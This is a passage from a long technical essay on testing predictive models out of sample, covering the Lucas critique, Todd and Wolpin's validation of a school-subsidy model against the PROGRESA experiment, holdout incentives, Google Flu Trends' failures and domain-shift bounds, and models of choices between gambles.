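$$y_t = 0.5\,(\pi_t - \pi_{t-1})$$

This equation still works after the move from 2% to 6%, correctly predicting that output will be 2% above normal in the first year and normal from then on. But if the government raised inflation by another point every year, people who stuck to the rule would be wrong by a point in the same direction every year, and it is hard to believe they wouldn't notice. Hendry allows that such a change could alter the rule.

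Hendry gives good reasons not to blame every failed forecast on the Lucas critique, but those reasons don't make the models safe for policy advice. In the simulation, a model fitted across the undetected change often gave the wrong sign for the effect of one variable on another, and Hendry warns that misleading advice would follow. The simulation also weakens one of Hendry's arguments, that researchers have found little evidence of the critique in practice. If their tests usually miss such changes, they would find little evidence whether or not the critique applied.

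### Asking an experiment

Economists who take Lucas seriously usually turn to structural models. They estimate what people want and what constraints they face, rather than fitting a rule for what people do, and then calculate what the same people would do under a new policy. This requires many assumptions, and Charles Manski has criticised economists for stating policy conclusions with a certainty that their assumptions don't justify. Rust (2013), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, considers the criticism valid but objects that Manski's alternative, which makes as few assumptions as possible, often produces ranges too wide to guide decisions.

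The assumptions matter less if somebody can check the prediction, which a change of policy sometimes makes possible. In 1982 an American firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise later estimated models on data from before the offer and used them to predict how workers would respond. Their structural model predicted the response better than a purely statistical one. A randomised experiment is a cleaner test, because it assigns the new policy at random and lets the researcher see what happens to similar people without it.

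Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 how demanding such a test can be. He took a programme that gave job training to disadvantaged workers chosen at random from a larger group, so the true average effect was easy to estimate. He then ignored the control group and compared the trainees with people from national surveys, using the standard econometric corrections for differences between them. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) reports that the estimates varied with the method and were often far from the experimental result. Later researchers came closer when they had detailed data on both groups from the same surveys and local labour markets, although one apparently successful method proved very sensitive to the choice of sample.

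LaLonde's methods need data on people who have been through the programme, so they cannot predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. In 1985 David Wise had tested a structural model on this harder task. He estimated a model of housing demand on families who received no rent subsidy, used it to predict what a subsidy would do, and compared the prediction with the results of an experiment. Few economists followed his example until Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin applied the idea to school subsidies in Mexico.

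### A subsidy inferred from children's wages

The Mexican government began PROGRESA in 1997 to keep poor children in school. Nearly all rural children went to school until the age of 11, but by 15 only 48% of boys and 40% of girls in Todd and Wolpin's sample still did. The programme paid families each month for every child who attended at least 85% of the time. Payments rose from 70 pesos in the third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in the ninth. Including some money for food and health, the payments added about a quarter to families' usual income.

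To measure the programme's effect, the government randomly assigned 320 of 506 villages to receive it and kept the other 186 as controls. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, estimated their model only on families without subsidies, using data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the other villages in 1997, before the subsidies began there. They then used the model to predict school attendance in the subsidised villages in 1998.

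This looks impossible at first. School was free, so no family in the data faced a higher or lower fee than another, and there was nothing from which to estimate the effect of a payment directly. But older children could work, and a family that sent a child to school gave up the wage. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a family that has one child and chooses between school and work. Let *y* be the parents' income, *w* the wage the child could earn and *b* the subsidy, and let *s* be 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if not. The family can spend

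$$C = y + w(1-s) + bs = (y+b) + (w-b)(1-s)$$

The right-hand side is what an unsubsidised family could spend if its income were *y* + *b* and its child's wage were *w* − *b*. If the model is right, the two families will make the same choice.

In the simplest version, an extra peso is worth the same to rich and poor families, so parental income drops out and only the wage matters. Suppose that 70% of children who could earn 100 pesos a week go to school, but 78% of otherwise similar children who could earn only 80. Then a subsidy of 20 pesos should raise attendance in the first group from 70% to 78%. More generally, if α is the average value that families put on school, σ is the spread of those values and *F* is the normal distribution function, the subsidy raises the probability of attendance by

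$$F\!\left(\frac{w-\alpha}{\sigma}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{w-b-\alpha}{\sigma}\right)$$

Differences in wages are enough to estimate α and σ, and *b* is known.

Ordinary cross-validation cannot test this step. A rival model in which parents respond to wages in the same way but ignore the subsidy would predict that the subsidy has no effect. But in the estimation data *b* is zero for every family, so both models make the same prediction for every child. They therefore get the same cross-validation score, however the researcher divides the sample and however many families it contains.

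The full model is much larger. Each year a couple decides whether to have another child, and whether each child from 6 to 15 will attend school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. Today's choice depends on how the parents expect to choose later, so the researchers have to solve the problem backwards from the end of the couple's life. Families cannot save or borrow, and each belongs to one of three types that differ in tastes and earning power. The data do not show a family's type, so the researchers have to infer it.

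Two parts of the argument seem especially fragile. Todd and Wolpin assume that distance from a city affects children's wages but not how much their parents value keeping them at home. They also observe wages only for children who work, about 8% of those aged 12 to 15, who have presumably accepted better offers than most. They estimate that the average offer was only a third of the average wage working children earned. Even among working children, the predicted wages were about 10% too high for boys and 28% too high for girls.

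### Predicted and actual attendance

In the data used to estimate the model, its predicted shares of children at school, at work and at home did not differ significantly from the actual shares at any age. This is weak evidence for the model, because Todd and Wolpin say they chose the form of the parents' preferences partly to improve the fit. Comparing the model's predictions with what the subsidised children did in 1998 is a better test.

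The table shows attendance in per cent and effects in percentage points. Todd and Wolpin calculated the experimental effect in three ways: the gap between subsidised and control villages in 1998, the change in the subsidised villages since 1997, and that change minus the change in the control villages. They also predicted the effect for each of the three unsubsidised groups by subtracting the group's actual attendance from the attendance the model predicted with a subsidy.

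| Children | Actual attendance with subsidy | Predicted attendance with subsidy | Effect in the experiment | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 71.4 | 72.3 | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 71.6 | 72.9 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
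| Girls 13–15, behind, with primary school finished | 51.5 | 58.7 | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, with primary school finished | 58.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

For all children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rates were within a percentage point of the actual rates. A forecast of no change after 1997 would have been 11.5 points too low for girls and 6.8 too low for boys. The result is impressive because nobody in the estimation data had received a subsidy. The model did worse for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, predicting attendance about seven points too high for girls and eight for boys.

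The model predicted the subsidy's effects less accurately than it predicted attendance rates. For boys, the predicted effect was roughly twice the experimental one, and a forecast of no effect would have been closer to the lowest experimental estimate, 3.1 points. The model still got boys' attendance in the subsidised villages almost right because two errors partly cancelled out. It predicted that 68.8% of boys in the control villages would attend in 1998, when 72.5% did, and then added too large an effect for the subsidy. The same thing happened with girls, whose predicted attendance was 13.1 points higher in the subsidised villages than in the control villages, against an actual gap of 7.9.

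The experiment was not very precise for this sample, which limits how much this result counts against the model. Todd and Wolpin used only families without land, which left 262 subsidised boys and 182 in the control villages. The gap of 3.8 points between them in 1998 has a standard error of about 4.2, even before allowing for the resemblance between children from the same village, so it is compatible with a true effect of 10 points or with no effect. In the full experiment, which included families with land, the effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls, as the model predicts. The journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), also presents the predictions as close to the experimental results, which is fair for girls but generous for boys.

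Families in the control villages might also have kept their children in school because they hoped to join the programme later, as many eventually did. This would make the measured effect too small. Programme staff took care not to tell these families about the programme, and Todd and Wolpin argue that the model fits 1998 about as well as 1997, when none of them could have known about it. The fit got worse for boys aged 12 to 15, from no error to 3.7 points, but there were so few boys that the change could easily be chance.

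The random choice of villages has an advantage that tests on economic forecasts lack. A forecaster whose model failed in 2008 could blame the financial crisis. A bad harvest in Mexico would have affected both groups of villages, so it could not explain why the model got the difference between them wrong. In their 2023 survey, Todd and Wolpin accordingly say that when such a prediction fails, the researcher knows that the problem lies with the model. (Sampling error is the exception, and here it is a large one.)

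### Why hold anything back?

From a statistical point of view, it is odd to leave the subsidised families out of the estimation. They are the only people in the data who show how anyone responds to a subsidy. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each model and for each value of its parameters, called a prior, and updates both with all the available data. A model gains credibility in proportion to its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the data before anyone estimated its parameters. By the ordinary rules of probability,

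$$p(\text{control, treated}) = p(\text{control}) \times p(\text{treated} \mid \text{control})$$

Testing a model only on the treated families uses the second factor and discards the first. A Bayesian has no reason to do that, and the usual worry about flexible models isn't one, because the marginal likelihood already penalises them. A model that allows for many possible datasets assigns a low probability to each.

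Schorfheide and Wolpin find the missing reason in the incentives of the people who build models. They imagine a policymaker who has run an experiment with a single subsidy and wants to know what a different subsidy would do. The treated and control averages cannot answer that, so the policymaker hires two modellers. Each uses a different household characteristic *x* to explain school attendance *y*:

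$$y = \beta x + \theta s + u$$

Here *s* is the subsidy and *u* is noise. Under each modeller's theory, θ also equals β, just as Todd and Wolpin's theory links the effect of a subsidy to the effect of a wage. This restriction makes the model structural, because it lets the modeller estimate the effect of a subsidy from families who never received one.

Now suppose that the policymaker hands over all the data and pays each modeller according to the marginal likelihood of the final model. A modeller can earn more by dropping the restriction, finding the values of β and θ that fit best, and then presenting a prior concentrated around them, as if the theory had predicted those values. The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility according to how widely the prior is spread, so a prior concentrated on values the modeller has already seen avoids the penalty. Both modellers can then report an excellent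 fit, but the estimate of θ is now practically the difference between the treated and control averages, which the policymaker could have calculated without a model.

Under the alternative arrangement, the modellers see only some of the outcomes. Each must state a probability distribution for the treatment effect in the full experiment, and the policymaker pays the logarithm of the probability density that the modeller gave to the actual result. This rule rewards honesty. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives her an expected payment of

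$$0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 = -0.61$$

while exaggerating to 90% gives −0.76. (A constant fee would make both positive.) In the same way, a modeller who believes the theory expects to lose money by distorting it to fit the data at hand. Once the policymaker has scored the predictions, both modellers receive the rest of the data and estimate their models again, so the final estimates still use everything.

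The numerical illustration has 1,000 observations, half with a subsidy of 2 and half with none, and the policymaker is considering a subsidy of 4. The two models are so similar that even an honest Bayesian with all the data would give the higher probability to the true one only 68% of the time. Schorfheide and Wolpin measure how much worse the policymaker's prediction is than that Bayesian's. This loss is much larger when the modellers see all the data than when some is withheld. It is smallest when the policymaker withholds half of the data and gives the modellers only the control group or only the treated group. Withholding too much makes the modellers' predictions imprecise, and withholding too little leaves the policymaker unable to distinguish the models.

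Holding data back helps because the modellers keep their theories intact, not because it picks the better model more reliably. With full access, the distorted models rank in almost the same order as the undistorted ones. Even with the best holdout sample, the policymaker makes the same choice as the ideal Bayesian only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the illustration, the household characteristic *x* varies twice as much as *s*, so it provides two thirds of the information about θ, and a modeller who drops the restriction loses that information.

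The result depends on the settings, as Schorfheide and Wolpin say, and on the assumption that one of the two models is true. If neither is, there is another reason to concentrate on the treated families, because much of the first factor in the equation above may reflect how well a model fits details unrelated to subsidies, such as the attendance of seven-year-olds, which hardly varies. A model could score higher on those details and still be wrong about the effect of subsidies.

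A more practical difficulty is that Todd and Wolpin had the outcomes for the subsidised villages and chose not to use them in estimation. Schorfheide and Wolpin know of no policymaker who has used a holdout sample to choose between models, and they say their argument applies to existing studies only if the researchers behaved as if they had not seen the data. Readers have to trust that they did, just as they have to trust that an economist did not run a backtest many times before publishing it.

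### Other subsidies, other countries

If the model is good enough, researchers can use it to compare policies that the government never tried. Todd and Wolpin calculated what would happen if families could count on each policy from the day they married.

| Policy | Years of school, girls | Years of school, boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Actual subsidy | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
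| Double the subsidy | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
| Nothing before grade 6, then 43% more | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

The fourth row is the most useful to a government. Almost every child attends the early grades anyway, so moving the money to later grades should buy about 25% more additional schooling for slightly less money. (Simply abolishing the early payments would lose about a third of the gain, because families use the money for a younger child to keep an older one in school.)

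But the experiment tested only the second row, and only for its effect over a single year. The families saw just one schedule of payments, so the prediction of how much more a 14-year-old would attend for a payment 43% higher depends on the model's assumptions about preferences and wages. A model could correctly predict the response to the actual payment and still get the response to the higher one wrong. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built a rather different model of the same programme, which treats each child's schooling as a separate decision, and also found that moving money to the older children would work well. Todd and Wolpin call the similarity perhaps surprising. It is somewhat reassuring, but both teams used data from the same experiment, and neither could check the answer against families who had received the altered payments.

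A larger programme might also raise children's wages, which an experiment in a few hundred villages would barely affect. If enough children leave work for school, employers may have to pay the remaining ones more, so families would give up more income by sending a child to school. When Todd and Wolpin simulated a 25% rise in children's wages, 85% of the gain in schooling remained for girls and 69% for boys. They chose 25% as an illustration because they did not know how employers would respond.

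Some policies involve motives that data on unsubsidised families cannot reveal. Todd and Wolpin give the example of a welfare payment that some women refuse because they are ashamed to take it. The strength of that shame can be estimated only from how many eligible women refuse the payment, so data from a control group, which is not offered it, cannot measure it. A researcher could instead estimate the model on the treated group and try to predict the control group's behaviour. This would still test the model, but it would not test whether the model can predict the effects of an untried policy.

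Experiments in several countries can test whether a recommendation holds in other countries. The World Bank study *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations* used a simpler model and pre-programme surveys to predict the effects of cash transfers in Mexico and Ecuador, and some of its predictions matched the experimental results well. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) judges predictions by the decisions they lead to. It compares recommendations about whom to pay from a structural model, from experts and from carrying over effects measured elsewhere. It applies this method to cash-transfer programmes in different countries, making predictions from experiments in other countries and scoring them with the local experiment.

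A less accurate model can lead to a better decision. Suppose that a subsidy is worth its cost if it raises attendance by at least 4 points, and that the true effects are 6 points for older children and 3 for younger ones. One model predicts effects of 12 and 1, and another predicts 6 and 4.5. The second is far more accurate, but a government that relied on it would pay for both groups and waste money on the younger children. A government that relied on the first would correctly pay only for the older ones. The local experiment can show which decision is better because it includes children of both ages with and without the subsidy. It could not test a decision to double the payment, because no children in it received that amount.

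## Google Flu Trends: a passed holdout test and a later failure

Circumstances usually change without warning while a model is in use, unlike in the Mexican experiment, where the government changed them deliberately, on a known date, and kept a control group. Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its model had passed a holdout test with a correlation of 0.97, but within a year it had missed the first wave of a pandemic. A revised model then estimated the peak of the 2012/13 flu season at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the actual figure was 6.1%.

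### Forty-five searches out of fifty million

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures take a week or two to appear, while Google can count searches within a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, therefore tried to estimate the current figure from searches. Their model was a straight line in log-odds:

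$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon$$

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of searches that are about flu.

To decide which searches to count in *Q*, the researchers tested each of the 50 million most common ones alone in each of nine regions, which took 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of data from four flu seasons. They cross-validated each model by fitting the line to 96 weeks at a time and checking how closely its estimates followed the CDC's figures in the other 32. They then ranked the searches by average correlation and added them together from the top. The total gave the best predictions with 45 searches. Accuracy dropped sharply when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

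The final test used 42 weeks of data, from March 2007 to May 2008, that had played no part in any earlier step. The average correlation across the regions was 0.97, higher than the 0.90 on the data used for fitting. This was a careful test by machine learning standards, and the holdout sample even came from a later period than the fitting data. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, took the similar correlations as a sign that Google had not overfitted.

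The test had two weaknesses, though. The 42 weeks contained only one complete flu season. And correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always double the true figure would have had a correlation of 1.

### Too low, then too high

A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the CDC's figures. Google revised the model in September 2009, so the table covers two versions. The total excess is the number of percentage points by which the share of visits exceeded its normal level for the time of year, summed over the weeks.

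| Period | Model | Peak share of visits, CDC | Peak share of visits, Google | Total excess, CDC | Total excess, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised | 7.7% | 7.1% | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| Winter 2012/13 | Revised | 6.1% | 10.6% | 27.3 | 73.2 |

The original model detected almost none of the extra illness in the first wave. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, report that its correlation with the official figures fell to 0.29 that spring and summer, compared with 0.95 for the revised model. That comparison favors the revised model because Google had used data from the same months to fit it. The second wave is a fairer test because most of its data was not used to fit either model. In that wave, the revised model's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, and the original's was 2.3.

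In the winter of 2012/13 the revised model overestimated the excess by a factor of 2.7. But it still did well on correlation with the CDC's figures, the measure Google had used in 2009. Its weekly estimates had an R-squared of 0.90, which is a correlation of about 0.95.

The overestimates had started earlier. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2011/12 season they were more than 50% too high. A simple forecast based on the time of year and the CDC's own figures, which typically arrived two weeks late, had an average absolute error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. Ginsberg and colleagues had not reported a comparison with such a benchmark.

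### Luck, searchers and the search engine

With so many candidates, some searches will match the flu figures by chance. If the 128 weeks were independent, the best of 50 million series of pure noise would have a correlation with flu of a little under 0.5, much too low to explain Google's results. But the weeks belong to only four winters, each with a rise and a fall. If they contain as much information as ten independent observations, the best of the 50 million would reach about 0.99. (Google also required a search to fit all nine regions, which made luck less likely, but flu tends to rise across the country in the same months.)

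A search series that rises every winter would pass the holdout test, whereas one that matched four winters by accident would usually fail in the fifth, so luck alone does not explain the result. People search for high school basketball every winter, and a model based on such searches will look accurate as long as flu also comes in winter. Stopping at 45 searches kept out the obvious cases, but many of the searches that remained were about other winter illnesses. According to Cook and colleagues, complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia accounted for 48% of the search volume in the original model, and related diseases such as strep throat for another 16%.

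In 2009 flu came in spring, and people searched differently. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still matched the official figures, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" were much rarer than expected given the amount of illness. Perhaps people search for different things when they are ill in summer, or perhaps this flu led them to worry less about bronchitis. The pandemic was both out of season and a new disease, so researchers cannot separate these explanations using the data.

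Alarming news reports in the winter of 2012/13 cannot explain the Google Flu Trends errors that began in August 2011. The usual explanation for that winter's errors is that the reports made healthy people search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic could inflate their estimates in this way.

Google had also changed its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone with a general question about flu to search for treatments. In February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial, because Google never published the full list of searches in the model and nobody outside the company could rerun the model.

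The timing does not fit perfectly either. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, report a larger mean squared error for 2010/11, before either change, than for 2011/12, although 2011/12 also had less flu. The error for 2012/13 was more than ten times that of any other season they studied. The search engine probably caused part of the steady overestimation, and something else, quite possibly the news, made 2012/13 so bad.

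### Changed inputs and changed relations

Write *x* for the inputs, such as the shares of various searches, and *y* for the outcome, such as the amount of flu. The probability of seeing a particular pair is

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

In a covariate shift, the first factor changes and the second stays the same. For example, a severe epidemic might cause more flu searches than in any earlier year, with each level of searching still indicating the same amount of illness as before. When the relation changes, the second factor changes. If Google's suggestions raise flu searches by half while no more people are ill, the same number of searches now indicates less flu. (The location shift in British output in 2008 was also a changed relation, since the same past growth was followed by lower growth than before.)

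A covariate shift does harm only if the rule was already inaccurate for some inputs and those inputs become more common, whereas a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can ruin even a rule that was perfect. Anyone who can see the inputs can detect a covariate shift immediately and re-estimate the model with more weight on the old cases that resemble the new ones, but they need new outcomes to detect a changed relation.

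Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put both problems into one inequality. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether there is a flu epidemic this week. Let *S* be the old setting, *T* the new one, *h* a prediction rule from some list *H*, and ε the rate at which a rule is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

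The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old setting, plus a distance between the two settings (½*d*), plus the combined error of the best single rule for both (λ). The distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules on the list, between how often the two rules disagree in the new setting and how often they disagree in the old one. λ is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any one rule on the list achieves.

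The proof compares *h* with the best single rule, *h*\*. In the new setting, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often than in the old setting, where they could disagree only if one of them was wrong. Adding these rates gives the inequality.

Suppose each rule on the list predicts an epidemic when an index of flu searches, from 0 to 100, is above that rule's cut-off. Two rules give different results when the index is between their cut-offs, so ½*d* is the largest change in the share of weeks when the index is within any one range.

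In a hypothetical covariate shift, an epidemic occurs whenever the index is above 50 in both settings, but the rule wrongly uses a cut-off of 60. The index is between 50 and 60 in 5% of the old weeks and 30% of the new ones, and no other range's share of weeks changes by more. In a hypothetical changed relation, the index is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both settings, and the rule uses a cut-off of 50, which is correct in the old setting. After Google adds its suggestions, the correct cut-off rises to 70.

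| | Covariate shift | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the old setting | 5% | 0% |
| Distance, ½*d* | 25% | 0% |
| Best single rule, λ | 0% | 20% |
| Upper limit on the new error | 30% | 20% |
| Actual new error | 30% | 20% |

A holdout sample from the old setting measures only the model's error in that setting. Its weeks have the old mix of inputs and the old relation between searches and flu, so the model's error on them would be the same whatever happened later. Google's 42 holdout weeks were slightly better than a random sample because they came after the data used for fitting, so they would have exposed a change that happened before May 2008.

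Estimating the distance doesn't require outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and if it does little better than guessing, the distance is small. (Their full bound adds a margin for estimating the distance from a limited sample.) But λ depends on outcomes in the new setting. The CDC published these within a couple of weeks for Google, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a new kind of borrower repays.

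The bound is an upper limit on the error. These examples were chosen so that the error equals the bound, but in most applications it will be lower. A large distance is therefore a reason to recheck a model, but it doesn't show that the model has failed.

### Testing against every possible population

In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that researchers should stop relying on cross-validation and holdout tests. They propose evaluating a method over all the training samples it might have received, all the populations that might have produced those samples, and all the populations whose outcomes it might have to predict. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this framework in the 1940s.

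A "state" in this framework is one possible pair of populations, the one that produces the data and the one to be predicted. The regret of a method in a given state is how much worse it does than the best available choice for that state. Dominitz and Manski favour choosing the method whose largest regret is smallest. Here is a made-up example with three ways of estimating flu, ignoring for now the variation between training samples:

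| Estimate based on | Squared error if search habits stay the same | Squared error if searches are inflated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Older official figures | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |

A holdout test on data from before the change measures only the errors in the first column, so it selects the search-based model. The smallest possible error is 1 before the change and 3 after it, and the combination's error is at most 1 above that minimum in either case.

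Dominitz and Manski give the example of a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. The patient's welfare is 1 if healthy and untreated, 0 if ill and untreated, and 0.8 if treated, so the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 0.2. If the true probability is 0.3, watching the patient gives an expected welfare of 0.7, which is 0.1 less than treating. If an algorithm would lead the doctor to make this mistake with a quarter of the training samples it might have received, its expected regret is 0.025. The researcher estimates that share by simulating many samples, repeats the calculation for a grid of other possible probabilities, and takes the largest expected regret.

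This takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 states and 1,000 simulated samples for each, a researcher has to estimate the model a million times. For Google's selection procedure, that would mean 450 trillion regressions. Dominitz and Manski admit that the calculation is not yet feasible for complex models with many inputs, such as one that predicts heart attacks from over 16,000 patient characteristics, and they call for research to make it feasible.

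The list of states also depends on who writes it, and in 2008 hardly anybody would have included "Google starts suggesting flu treatments". But a cruder test would have been easy. Ginsberg and colleagues had already considered the possibility of a panic, so they could have doubled the search shares in their data and calculated how far the estimates went wrong.

Dominitz and Manski go too far when they write that holdout tests and cross-validation "cannot yield generalizable lessons". Hoeffding's inequality implies that the result of a holdout test does generalise to new cases from the same distribution. One of their reviewers objected that machine learning had achieved breakthroughs nobody could have imagined 15 years earlier. Dominitz and Manski agreed that prediction in stable populations had improved remarkably, but they credited more data, faster computers and new methods, and saw no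 evidence that the tests had contributed. That seems ungenerous, since researchers used those tests to decide which new methods to keep.

The two sides disagree less about changing populations. When Breiman argued for test-set accuracy in 2001, the statistician David Cox replied that predicting under quite different conditions is hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process, and Breiman agreed.

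### Repairing the estimates

Kandula and Shaman think critics judged Google Flu Trends by a standard it wasn't meant to meet, since its developers had offered it as a supplement to official reporting. They also point out that the CDC's first figure for any week is provisional, because some doctors report late. Earlier comparisons mostly used the final figures, which nobody had at the time.

They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, refitted every week. Its inputs were the last three weeks of official figures, Google's estimates for the same weeks, and Google's estimate for the current week. The forest could learn how far off Google had recently been and adjust for it, much as an intercept correction does for an economic forecast. Over four ordinary seasons, this reduced the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for the CDC's provisional figures.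 In 2012/13 it reduced the error by 89% (their abstract gives 80%), from 5.75 to 0.62.

That is a large improvement, but in 2012/13 the provisional figures alone had an error of only 0.43. So adding the search data improved the estimates in ordinary winters but made them slightly worse in the winter that made Google Flu Trends notorious. Kandula and Shaman also designed the correction after they knew about the failure. They provide better evidence by reporting that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the unusual 2017/18 and 2018/19 seasons.

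Occasional re-estimation achieved less. Google's revision of 2009 worked for the second wave of the pandemic and failed three years later. It revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, but Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not much better than earlier ones, and Google closed the service in 2015. Ben-David and colleagues show what re-estimation can do in principle. If a researcher chooses a rule by a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on the new setting and 1 − α on the old, that average differs from the true error in the new setting by at most

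$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda\right)$$

A larger α makes this gap smaller, but the estimates then depend on fewer data and become less precise.

Flu forecasters today mostly work with official data and combine several models. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found in the 2024/25 season that adding emergency department visits improved its flu model more than adding Google symptom searches or wastewater measurements. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that no type of model was consistently the best in the CDC's forecasting challenge, but the CDC's combined forecast was among the best every year.

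CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compares 39 models that forecast weekly hospital admissions for flu. The combined forecast came seventh and was one of only 12 that consistently beat a forecast of no change from the previous week in every state and nationally. Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that an AI model from Google came first.

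Sudden changes are still difficult to forecast. The CDC's combined forecast gave a range of likely outcomes for each week, but it missed the steep rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a similar problem the winter before. Most of the German models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would start to fall in late January, about two weeks before they did.

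## Choices between lotteries: accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere

The failure of Google Flu Trends is limited evidence about how flexible methods cope with new settings in general, because it went through only one series of changes. Experiments on gambling allow a more systematic test. Economists have asked many groups of people in many countries how much various gambles are worth to them. A researcher can fit a model to one group's answers, test it on another's, and repeat this for every pair of groups.

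### What a gamble is worth

In a typical experiment, a subject considers a gamble such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of nothing. She states the sure payment she would value just as much, known as her certainty equivalent. The model must predict her answer from the two prizes and their probabilities.

According to expected utility theory, she converts each prize into utility, averages the utilities using the probabilities as weights, and values the gamble at the sum of money that has this utility. A common version for gains has a single parameter, *a*:

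$$\text{certainty equivalent} = \left(p\,z_1^{\,a} + (1-p)\,z_2^{\,a}\right)^{1/a}$$

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the prizes and *p* is the probability of the first. If *a* is 1, she values every gamble at its expected value, which is $5 here. If *a* is lower, she is averse to risk. Suppose she says $3. Then 0.5 × 10ᵃ must equal 3ᵃ, so *a* is ln 0.5 / ln 0.3, or about 0.58. An economist can now predict her answer to a gamble she has not seen, such as a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10:

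$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{0.58} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.58}\right)^{1/0.58} \approx 10.87$$

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use these two gambles to compare expected utility with a decision tree. The tree has seen a single answer, $3, so it predicts $3 for every gamble. If the subject values the second gamble at $11, the tree's squared error is 64, while that of expected utility is about 0.02. But if the task is to predict another person's answer to the first gamble, and that person says $4, both models predict $3 and do equally badly. (The paper gives a parameter equivalent to an *a* of 0.36, which would make the first gamble worth only $1.46, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

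Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. It replaces *p* with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

This version's four parameters are δ, γ and separate values of *a* for gains and losses. It can explain the answer of $3 without any curvature in utility. With *a* at 1 and δ at 3/7, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.3. γ doesn't affect the weight at 50%, so the first answer doesn't determine it. With γ at 1, the second gamble is worth $10.45, and its value rises towards $13 as γ falls towards zero. Expected utility, once fitted to the first answer, allowed only $10.87.

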